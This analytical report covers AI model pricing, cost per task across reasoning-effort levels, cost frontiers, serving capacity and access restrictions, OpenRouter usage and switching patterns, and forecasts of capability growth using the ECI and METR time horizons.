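Anthropic cut the token prices of its top model by 20% in November, from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1 to $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The cost per task still doubled, from $13.04 to $26.54. If the mix of tokens and the cache discount stayed about the same, Fable 5.2 used roughly 2.5 times as many tokens per task as Fable 5.1.

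A model from a developer's cheaper product line can cost more to use than one from a more expensive line. Claude Sonnet 5 belongs to a cheaper line than Claude Opus 4.8 and scored lower, but it cost more per task without promotional pricing, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* notes that Gemini 3.5 Flash cost more to run on the Index than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

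### The cost of reasoning effort

The last few points of a model's score are often the most expensive. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's results on version 5.0.1 of the Index, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Effort | Score | Output tokens for the whole Index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
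| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

The Korean edition of Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* puts the cost at $1.42 per task at low effort and $6.24 at max. Going from low to medium effort adds 9 points for about 8 million tokens, while going from high to max adds 2 points for about 29 million.

Claude Opus 5.5 has an even wider range. Artificial Analysis found that on version 5.0 it scored 35 at low effort for $0.98 per task and 58 at max effort for $10.04. A buyer with about a dollar to spend per task would do much better with GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55 at max effort for $1.27. Leaderboards usually show a model at its highest effort, so someone who uses the default setting pays less but gets weaker performance than the top row shows.

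### Score and cost together

A model is on the cost frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, if no other model scores higher at the same or lower cost, or matches its score at a lower cost. Models that are not on the frontier are poor value at any budget.

The table applies this rule to the costs Artificial Analysis published on 17 July 2026, after four companies released models within eight days.

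| Model | Score | Cost per task | A model that beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $2.75 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (new) | 59 | $1.04 | – |
| Kimi K3 (new) | 57 | $0.94 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.80 | Kimi K3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $0.99 | Kimi K3 |
| Grok 4.5 (new) | 54 | $0.31 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (new) | 51 | $0.21 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (new) | 51 | $0.26 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | $0.32 | GPT-5.6 Luna |

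Before these releases, the four older models in the table would all have been on the frontier. Eight days later, only Fable 5 was still on it. First place had not changed, but a buyer willing to give up one point could now save 62%.

The same calculation for five models in November, on version 5 of the Index, looks like this:

| Model | Score | Cost per task | A model that beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
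| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | $6.44 | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | $7.76 | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | $10.04 | Gemini 4 Neon |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | about $0.94 | – |

Neon costs 76% less than Fable 5.2 and scores 4 points lower, while GPT-6.2 Sol costs about 96% less and scores 8 points lower. The cost for GPT-6.2 Sol is calculated from Artificial Analysis' statement that it matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost.

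GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores about 62 points, could change this result, because it would beat Neon too if it costs $6.44 per task or less. That is quite possible, since Artificial Analysis reported on 17 November that OpenAI held most of the frontier and that Anthropic and Meta held the rest.

Neon's release a day later left the top two models in place, but it made Carbon hard to justify. Carbon was half price until 30 November, at about $3.88 per task compared with Neon's $6.44. But at a lower effort setting, Neon matched Carbon's score for slightly less than Carbon's discounted price, according to Artificial Analysis.

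The frontier also depends on the type of task. On the coding agent index, Neon scored 59 in Google's coding tool and cost $6.86 per task. Fable 5.2, at its second-highest effort setting, scored 58 in Anthropic's tool and cost $15.47 per task. A buyer who wanted only a coding agent would have had little reason to pay for the model at the top of the Intelligence Index.

Costs from July and November can't be compared directly, because newer versions of the Index have different and often longer tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the model's cost at max effort as $1.67 per task on version 4.1.1. That rose to $3.26 on version 4.3 and $6.24 on version 5.0, although its token prices stayed the same.

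### Falling prices for a fixed score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. They combined data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI on what it cost to run models on benchmarks.

Cheaper hardware, more efficient algorithms and competition between companies all contributed to the fall in prices. To isolate the effect of algorithms, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which limits the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. They attributed a price drop of about a factor of 3 a year to more efficient algorithms.

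Other estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely. The talk that Conffab summarised gave a fall by a factor of 10 to 100 within 6 to 18 months. The slowest of these rates, a factor of 10 in 18 months, is equivalent to a factor of 4.6 a year. Zhu's estimate is a fall of about 52% a year, or a factor of 2.1. The studies probably measure different things, since the lowest price for reaching a given score can fall quickly while the typical price of models at that level falls slowly.

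How much the price falls also depends on the score chosen. In late October 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 for $6.24, and three weeks later GPT-6.2 Sol had the same score for about $0.94, which is 85% less. But GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27 in October, so the price of scoring at least 55 fell by only about 26% over the same period. Neither figure is a good basis for a yearly rate.

All these estimates assume that two models with the same score are equally useful. If developers have tuned the cheaper model to the test, or if the test is saturated, the cheaper model may be worse than its score suggests, and the measured fall in price will be too large.

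### Why the newest models can still cost more

The price of reaching a given score can fall quickly while the best model becomes more expensive, because the best model keeps changing. For example, if the price of any given score falls by 80% a year but each year's best model costs 50% more at launch than the last, someone who always switches to the newest best model pays 50% more each year for the same amount of use.

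| Level of performance | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model of year 1 | $10.00 | $2.00 | $0.40 |
| Best model of year 2 | – | $15.00 | $3.00 |
| Best model of year 3 | – | – | $22.50 |

After two years, a buyer who is satisfied with the first level pays 96% less, while one who always wants the best model pays more than twice as much.

Anthropic's top models have become more expensive to use. Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of cached input by 75%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). Fable 5.2 then doubled the cost per task. Conffab attributes higher spending in general to larger models, longer reasoning and agents that take many steps.

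Willison (2026) reported in August that DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, at the low-priced end of the market, cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. Fable 5.2's output tokens cost about 150 times as much.

### When the most expensive model is the cheapest choice

Many tasks can't justify the price of Fable 5.2, as Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue. Whether a particular task can depends mostly on what a failure costs. If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and causes a loss of F when it fails, the expected cost is:

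c + (1 − p) × F

The example below uses the November costs with invented success rates of 75% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 84% for Neon and 90% for Fable 5.2. A buyer would have to measure these rates on their own tasks, because an Index score is not a success rate.

| Loss from a failure | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $5.94 | $9.64 | $28.54 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
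| $100 | $25.94 | $22.44 | $36.54 | Gemini 4 Neon |
| $1,000 | $250.94 | $166.44 | $126.54 | Claude Fable 5.2 |

Fable 5.2 costs $20.10 more per attempt than Neon and fails 6 percentage points less often. It is cheaper overall when a failure costs more than $335 ($20.10 / 0.06). A failure could easily cost that much if a lawyer has to redo a contract or an engineer has to repair a database. If the failure rates were 2 points apart, the threshold would be about $1,000.

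A buyer with a reliable and cheap way to detect failures could try GPT-6.2 Sol first and run Fable 5.2 only on the 25% of tasks that Sol fails, for an average of $7.58 per task. If Fable 5.2 solved 60% of those, the overall success rate would be 90%, the same as using Fable 5.2 for everything. With a loss of $1,000 per failure, the expected cost per task would be $107.58, compared with $126.54 for using Fable 5.2 for everything.

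Running Sol a second time would be cheaper still, but it helps only when the first failure was partly due to chance. This approach suits software with good automatic tests, but usually not legal opinions, because checking one may take an expert longer than $26.54 would pay for.

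## Serving capacity, restricted access and actual use

A buyer willing to pay for one of the best models can't always get it. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model entered the Intelligence Index in third place. Within days, Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026).

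### Why capacity runs out

The chips that run a model have to keep its parameters in fast memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, a single copy of the model fills the memory of 14 chips that hold 200 gigabytes each. Some models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek R1, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

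Long answers also use up capacity, because each request occupies memory until it is finished. The average number of requests in progress is the number that arrive per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. Kimi K3 wrote about 33 tokens a second and GLM-5.2 about 177, so an answer of 10,000 tokens took about five minutes on the first and just under one on the second. If 1,000 such requests arrive every minute, the provider has about 5,000 in progress at Kimi K3's speed and 940 at GLM-5.2's. Providers can fit more requests on the same chips by processing them in larger batches, but then each request runs more slowly.

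Demand also rises and falls. If demand in the busiest hour is three times the average, a provider with just enough chips for that hour leaves two-thirds of its capacity idle on average. Growth makes planning harder. Taboga estimates that OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models, handled 7.5 trillion tokens a week in January 2026 and 58 trillion a week in July.

Waiting times become long well before a system is full. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals, the average time to complete a request is:

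time without waiting / (1 − share of capacity in use)

A one-minute request takes two minutes on average when the system is at 50% of capacity, 10 minutes at 90% and 20 minutes at 95%. Systems with many servers have shorter waits, but these also rise steeply near full capacity.

### How providers limit demand

Moonshot's pause protected its existing subscribers by turning away new ones. A provider can instead limit how much each person uses. Google did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, according to *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025). It first gave developers a free experimental version with a usage limit, and later a preview version without the limit. The paper doesn't give Google's reason. The limit may have saved scarce capacity, or only kept down the cost of giving the model away.

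Providers could also raise prices until demand fits their capacity, but they rarely change a price after launch. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that the list price of a proprietary model changed in only 4.8% of months. Two heavily used models did become more expensive: Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Flash in August 2026. In both cases the developer ended a low introductory price once many people were using the model, so the increases are not evidence of a shortage.

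Providers can also steer users to a smaller model. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, it also offered a cheaper version, Flash-Lite. Fradkin found that the rapid growth in use came from the main model, so offering a cheaper alternative doesn't necessarily free up capacity. Another option is to lower the default reasoning effort, as Anthropic did in Claude Code in March 2026, although its stated reason was long waits, not a lack of chips.

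Routing sends requests wherever there is spare capacity. OpenRouter can choose a host by price or speed, or switch to a fallback model the developer selected in advance. Routing works best for open-weight models, because any company with enough chips can run them. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found 14 open-weight models with at least ten hosts each in late 2025, while most proprietary models had only one. Among hosts of the same model, about one in seven was more than five times as fast as the slowest.

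### Access limited by government

Governments can also restrict access to a model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter about its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic then needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

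The order applied only to people who were not US nationals, but Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the order cited national security and that the government did not publish it. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

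In its report on the end of these controls, DW said OpenAI had also been asked to limit GPT-5.6, then its newest model, to vetted partners.

Fable 5 stayed on the leaderboards during the 19 days when the public couldn't use it. It remained first on the Intelligence Index, and Epoch AI's method counts those days as part of the model's lead on the ECI. Arena added Fable 5 to its search table on 15 June, three days after the withdrawal.

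Arena recalculated Fable 5's coding, image, document and search scores using only votes cast since 1 July, when the model returned. The changelog gives no reason for the cutoff.

Restricted access can also keep a strong model off Arena, because a model that only vetted partners can use doesn't normally meet Arena's availability rule.

### What people use on OpenRouter

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Most of their results cover November 2024 to November 2025. They could see records such as the model, the time and the number of tokens, but not the prompts or answers. They identified tasks from labels that an automatic classifier had given to about 0.25% of prompts.

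Proprietary models averaged 70% of tokens over the year, Chinese open-weight models 13% and other open-weight models about 14%. Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the study. Anthropic received more than 60% of the spending on programming for most of that time. By contrast, about half of open-weight models' tokens went to role-play, such as interactive stories and conversations with fictional characters.

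Two of the five authors work at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and three at OpenRouter, which earns a fee on the traffic it handles. The data leaves out most of the market, although the researchers describe it as representative. It excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude through the companies' own apps, firms that buy directly from a developer, and models that people run on their own computers. Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry alone processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, about as many as the whole OpenRouter study covered.

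The shares also changed quickly after the study ended. Aubakirova and colleagues thought open-weight models had settled at roughly 30% of use. The table gives Taboga's estimates for the proprietary models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens on OpenRouter | Tokens from the four companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
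| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The four companies' share of traffic fell by almost two-thirds in the first half of 2026, although their own traffic nearly tripled. Their share of spending must have been much higher than their 23% share of tokens, because their tokens cost more. Taboga cites average 2025 prices of $1.86 per million tokens for proprietary models and $0.23 for open ones. If the four companies' tokens had sold at the higher price and all others at the lower, the four would have received about 71% of the money.

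### How use responds to price

Aubakirova and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's price and its use. A model that was 10% cheaper was used only 0.5 to 0.7% more on average. They conclude that demand responds weakly to price, but the comparison can't show this because better models tend to cost more and also attract more users, which hides the effect of price.

Two other studies address this problem. Zhang and colleagues compared models while adjusting for capability, speed, developer and other features. Demirer and colleagues compared the prices that different hosts charged for the same model from day to day.

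| Study | What it compares | Extra use when the price is 10% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models, without adjusting for quality | 0.5–0.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Different models, adjusted for quality | about 7% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same model | slightly more than 10% |

The last figure is the best evidence that buyers respond to price, but it applies to an unusually easy switch, since the buyer keeps the same model. There is less evidence about what happens when a developer changes the price of its own model, because developers so rarely do this. For this reason, Lisk (2026) had to group models together in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*.

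Subscribers may behave differently from developers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 69 paying ChatGPT users about what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% said they would keep their plan, 22% would choose a cheaper one, 20% would switch to a competitor and 14% would stop using AI tools. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would switch runs from about 11% to 30%, and people don't always do what they say they will.

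### How long users stay

Aubakirova and colleagues also followed cohorts, groups of users who started using a model in the same month. Most users soon left. The cohorts with the highest retention started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, and about 40% of their users were still active in the fifth month. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no cohort that stood out.

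The researchers think a model keeps its users if it is the first to solve a problem they have, because these users then build their software around it and have little reason to leave. The researchers also think this can happen only while people see the model as one of the best available.

This is plausible, but the data fits other explanations too. People who try a model in its first weeks may be more committed users in general. Later users also have less time before a better model comes out. Because the data ends in November 2025, users who joined after July had not reached their fifth month, so the comparison with them covers a shorter period.

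Some users who leave a model after a new release later come back. Several cohorts of DeepSeek users shrank and then grew again, perhaps because people had tried other models and preferred DeepSeek.

### How quickly buyers change models

Zhang and colleagues tracked how much money each model earned on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. They followed 62 models that were among the most capable when they entered the marketplace. Starting from the fourth week after entry, the typical model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks and three-quarters within 20. After a year, it had about 4% of its initial share left.

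How quickly a model lost share depended on the task. Its share of programming halved in nine weeks and its share of role-play in 29 weeks, while its share of translation didn't fall during the first year. Programmers may switch faster because a better model saves them more work, while an older model may already translate well enough.

Buyers take time to respond to a better model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 88% of the gap between a model's current and eventual share, measured on a logarithmic scale, remains after each week. After n weeks, buyers have therefore made 1 − 0.88ⁿ of the adjustment, which is 32% after three weeks, 59% after seven and 78% after 12. The median lead on the ECI lasts about seven weeks, so a typical leader loses first place when buyers have made only about three-fifths of their adjustment to its release.

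A model's share can fall even if its users stay. Among the 28 models that OpenRouter still offered a year after their release, the typical share of tokens fell by 91%, but revenue fell by only 8% because the market had grown about twelvefold, with many new buyers choosing newer models.

This helps reconcile two seemingly conflicting findings. Zhang and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of a model's lost share to newer models from other companies. But MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a workshop summary, concludes that a new model rarely draws its users from competitors. In the weeks after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, Fradkin saw a clear fall in the use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not of other companies' models. A competitor can gain share by attracting new customers, even if nobody leaves the older model. The first finding also covers a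 year, while the second covers a few weeks.

Many firms use only one model. In Demirer and colleagues' data from Microsoft Azure, the share of firms that used several in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still sent more than 90% of their traffic to a single model, which suggests that they were mainly trying out the others. Azure offered few proprietary models besides OpenAI's at the time, so the data is weak evidence about switching between model developers. Two of the study's four authors work at Microsoft.

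### What makes switching easy or hard

OpenRouter gives all its models a common interface, so a developer can switch models by changing one line of text. Applications that switch this way often adopt new models quickly. Zhang and colleagues studied 277 applications and found that a new frontier model typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching OpenRouter. A large price difference can also justify a complete switch. Taboga notes that the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

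Outside such a marketplace, the technical change can be the smallest part of switching models. A firm may have adjusted its prompts to suit one model, connected the model to its databases and set up permissions for each tool. Before switching, it has to rerun its tests to make sure that existing tasks still work. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that old and new versions of open-weight models stayed in use at the same time. The work of retesting is a plausible reason, but the data is a snapshot and can't show why individual firms kept using the old versions.

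These costs matter less to large users. If testing a new model costs $20,000 and switching to it would cut a firm's bill by 30%, a firm that spends $100,000 a month recovers the cost in 20 days. A firm that spends $1,000 a month needs more than five years, and many better models will have come out by then.

Contracts and data rules can rule out a model. Banks, hospitals and public agencies may need a supplier that stores data in a particular country and accepts legal liability. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech Republic adopted a similar restriction for its state administration in July. Open-weight models can avoid some of these problems because a firm can run them on its own computers. The firm then has to provide the chips and staff.

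Users have to switch when a developer shuts down the model version they use. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral shut down model versions after a median of 16 months. The final notice came about five months before shutdown. By then the typical version had only 2.5% of its peak share, so most of the switching had already happened.

### Does a higher rank lead to more use?

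Use often jumps when a company releases a model. The release brings publicity, new abilities and sometimes a temporary discount, so although the model may take first place on a leaderboard at about the same time, this doesn't show that the rank caused the jump. xAI, for example, gave its models away for a time in 2025, and its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 became one of the most used on OpenRouter.

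Models can also become popular without ranking first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, while OpenAI's o1 led the ECI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which never led the ECI. Gemini 2.0 Flash was not among the best models on benchmarks, but people soon used it more than any other model in Fradkin's comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro led many benchmarks at release, and its use grew quickly but remained below that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The limit on the free version may have held Gemini 2.5 Pro back.

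Most use goes to models that score below the best one. Demirer and colleagues took each model's score on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index, on a scale from 0 to 1, and weighted it by the model's traffic. In December 2025, the best model scored more than 0.7, but 90% of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less. The weighted average score was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation.

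Capability still strongly affects use. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, for models with the same price and other features, an advantage of one standard deviation in measured capability multiplies a model's share of use by about 15. By the same formula, an advantage of 0.05 standard deviations would raise it by only about 15%. If buyers respond to capability in this way, a narrow lead should bring a small gain, and moving from second place to first should bring no extra gain. The estimate may also include the effect of qualities that benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability, if more capable models tend to have them.

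None of these studies separates the effect of rank from the effect of capability. A better test would use cases in which the rank changed but the models didn't, such as the weeks in July 2026 when Claude Opus 4.7 was ahead of Fable 5 on Arena's coding table. A rise in use of Opus 4.7 during those weeks, compared with similar models, would be evidence that the rank itself attracts users. Fable 5's return on 1 July complicates this case, so the test would need many such rank changes.

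## What changing ranks mean for forecasts of AI progress

On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best ECI score, 162.5 points. A trend line that Epoch AI had fitted to the leading models predicted 165.3 points for a new leader released on 3 September, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. Two strong models came out that week, and Lee's later analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164, both within about a point of the prediction. The trend line did not indicate that OpenAI's model would score higher than Anthropic's.

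### Three different forecasts

A forecast of AI progress can be about the best score at a future date, which company will hold it, or when AI will be able to do a particular job. Frequent changes of leader matter mostly for forecasts of which company will lead.

| Release date | Company | New best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | A | 150 |
| 1 March | B | 152 |
| 1 May | C | 154 |
| 1 July | A | 156 |
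| 1 September | B | 158 |
| 1 November | C | 160 |

The best score rises by 12 points a year in even steps, although the leader changes every two months. If A's July release slips by two weeks, a forecast of the best score on 5 July will be 2 points too high, which is two months of progress, and a forecast that A would be in first place that day will be wrong. If all three companies slow down equally, forecasts of the order will still be right, but forecasts of the scores will be too high.

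Neither forecast gives the date when AI will be able to do a particular real-world task. A firm that wants to know when AI can run its payroll unsupervised also has to know what score that takes. If the required score could be anything from 165 to 180 points, the date is uncertain by 15 months in this example, even with a perfect forecast of the scores.

### How the ECI joins old and new tests

A forecast over several years needs a single scale, but few tests stay useful for that long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* connects the tests with a logistic formula:

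score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the test's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a test with a steep slope, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.

Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1 per point, and the old test has a difficulty of 130.

1. Model A takes only the old test and scores 73%. The formula gives that score when C − D is 10, so A's capability is 140.
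2. Model B takes both tests. It scores 88% on the old one, so its capability is 150. It scores 27% on the new one, so the new test's difficulty is 160.
3. Model C takes only the new test and scores 50%, so its capability is 160.

A and C have no test in common, but B's results put C 20 points above A. The formula also predicts that A would get 12% on the new test and C would get 95% on the old one. Researchers can check such predictions by running the models.

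Without B, the gap between A and C could be any size. Errors in B's results also carry over to other models. If luck had raised B's score on the old test from 88% to 90%, the estimates for B, the new test and C would all be 2 points higher, which is as much as a typical new leader gains. Such errors matter more on a saturated test, where the difference between 97% and 98% corresponds to about 4 points.

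The paper's real data had many such links, with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the scores. Epoch AI repeats the whole calculation whenever it updates the ECI.

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, C − D, so its results stay the same if every C and D rises by the same number. They also stay the same if every C and D doubles and the slopes halve. The researchers therefore had to choose a zero point and a unit, and they based both on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. On that scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on this scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year.

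A single number for each model works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. The formula failed where companies' models have different strengths. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

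### Two descriptions of the trend

Epoch AI has published two analyses of how the best ECI score has risen. The older one fits a single line with a bend, and the newer one fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models.

| | Line with a bend | Separate lines |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2021 to December 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
| Earlier pace | 8.3 points a year | 6 points a year |
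| Later pace | 15.5 points a year | 14 points a year |
| Start of the faster pace | 8 April 2024 | 12 September 2024, with the first reasoning models |

The separate lines don't have to meet, and in mid-September 2024 the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the other, equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier pace. A line with a bend can't jump, so it has to steepen sooner to reach the same level. This probably explains why the bend comes five months before the first reasoning models, and it may also explain part of the steeper slope.

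There is good evidence that progress accelerated somewhat, but the size and date of the change are uncertain. When Epoch AI resampled the data, a line with a bend fit better than a straight line in 90% of samples by one standard measure and in about 80% by a stricter one. The 90% intervals are 13 to 18 points a year for the pace after the bend and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

The table shows how the choice of models and dates changes a one-year forecast. Each row starts from Fable 5's 162.5 points in June 2026.

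| Basis for the forecast | Points a year | Best score in June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models | 6 | 168.5 |
| Straight line from GPT-4 to Fable 5 | 11.2 | 173.7 |
| Reasoning models | 14 | 176.5 |
| Line with a bend, later part | 15.5 | 178.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro only | 20.3 | 182.7 |

Epoch AI's two descriptions lead to forecasts only 1.5 points apart. The highest forecast is based on just five months of releases. Extending that period by seven weeks to include Fable 5 lowers the rate from 20 points a year to 17.

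Even the well-supported forecasts are imprecise. For a new leader released on 1 January 2027, Epoch AI's line gives 170 points, with a 90% range of 166 to 176. That range spans more than eight months of progress. The line applies to a new leader's score on its release day. The best score stays flat between releases, so it can fall below the line. On 27 August 2026, the line had reached 165.0 while the best score was 162.5.

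These ranges assume that the trend continues. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, because reasoning models then appeared. On Epoch AI's newer data, the error could have been much larger. Extending the trend line for non-reasoning models to August 2025 gives about 138 points, but GPT-5 scored 150 that month.

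The trend may also be a curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight shapes by fitting each one to early data and measuring how well it predicted later scores. The pair of separate lines did best overall, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well. The choice between them matters little for a short forecast but more for a long one. If the best score is rising by 14 points a year and that pace increases by 3 points a year every year, the score will be 1.5 points higher after one year than at a constant pace, and 13.5 points higher after three years.

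The same report found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures: the ECI, a mathematics index and the length of tasks AI can complete. The exception was WeirdML V2, on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and companies can easily train on the results. A forecast for law or management based on the ECI may therefore be too optimistic.

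### From a score to the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a scale that is easier to relate to real work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for a task that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates this horizon from more than a hundred software tasks.

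The forecast depends on which models the trend includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time for time horizons of 196.5 days over the full period, almost the same as in the previous version. For models since 2023, the previous version gave 165 days. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* covers only models since 2024 and finds about tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 110 days.

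In the data Epoch AI used, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4.8 hours when Anthropic released it in November 2025. The table shows when the best model would have reached 40 hours, a working week, if it had followed each trend from that point.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Growth a year | 40 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full period | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | July 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times | April 2027 |
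| Since 2024 | 110 days | 10 times | October 2026 |

The starting point was even less certain than the trend. The interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1.8 to 20.4 hours. With a doubling time of 165 days, that range alone spreads the forecast from May 2026 to December 2027. METR notes that its updated tests contain relatively few tasks the latest models can't do, which makes long horizons hard to measure. The horizons are also based on a 50% success rate, which is too low for work that nobody checks.

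The ECI gives a similar rate. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, or grow sevenfold in a year. This conversion may no longer hold for newer models.

METR's data also shows an acceleration in 2024, of about 40% from October, compared with about 90% from April on the ECI. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that both accelerations could come from a shared flaw in measurement, because the benchmarks are not independent of the models. For example, test makers choose tasks that current models can almost do, and developers train their models for the skills that popular tests measure. This is a good reason not to count the two results as separate evidence, but it doesn't show that the acceleration was an illusion, because the models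 did get better at those tasks.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a large share of companies' computing budgets. Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up instead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

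METR had access to internal data that no public leaderboard includes, but outsiders can't check its estimate. Globaia calls the estimate subjective and notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's view of what was holding research back changed several times during the work. Its benchmark trend came from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. That trend was steeper than the one Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

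Public scores can't yet confirm or rule out such a change. If the best ECI score had started rising twice as fast on 9 June 2026, the trend would have reached 168.6 points by 3 September instead of 165.3. Astra's 166 is closer to the slower trend, but both trend values are well inside Epoch AI's 90% range.

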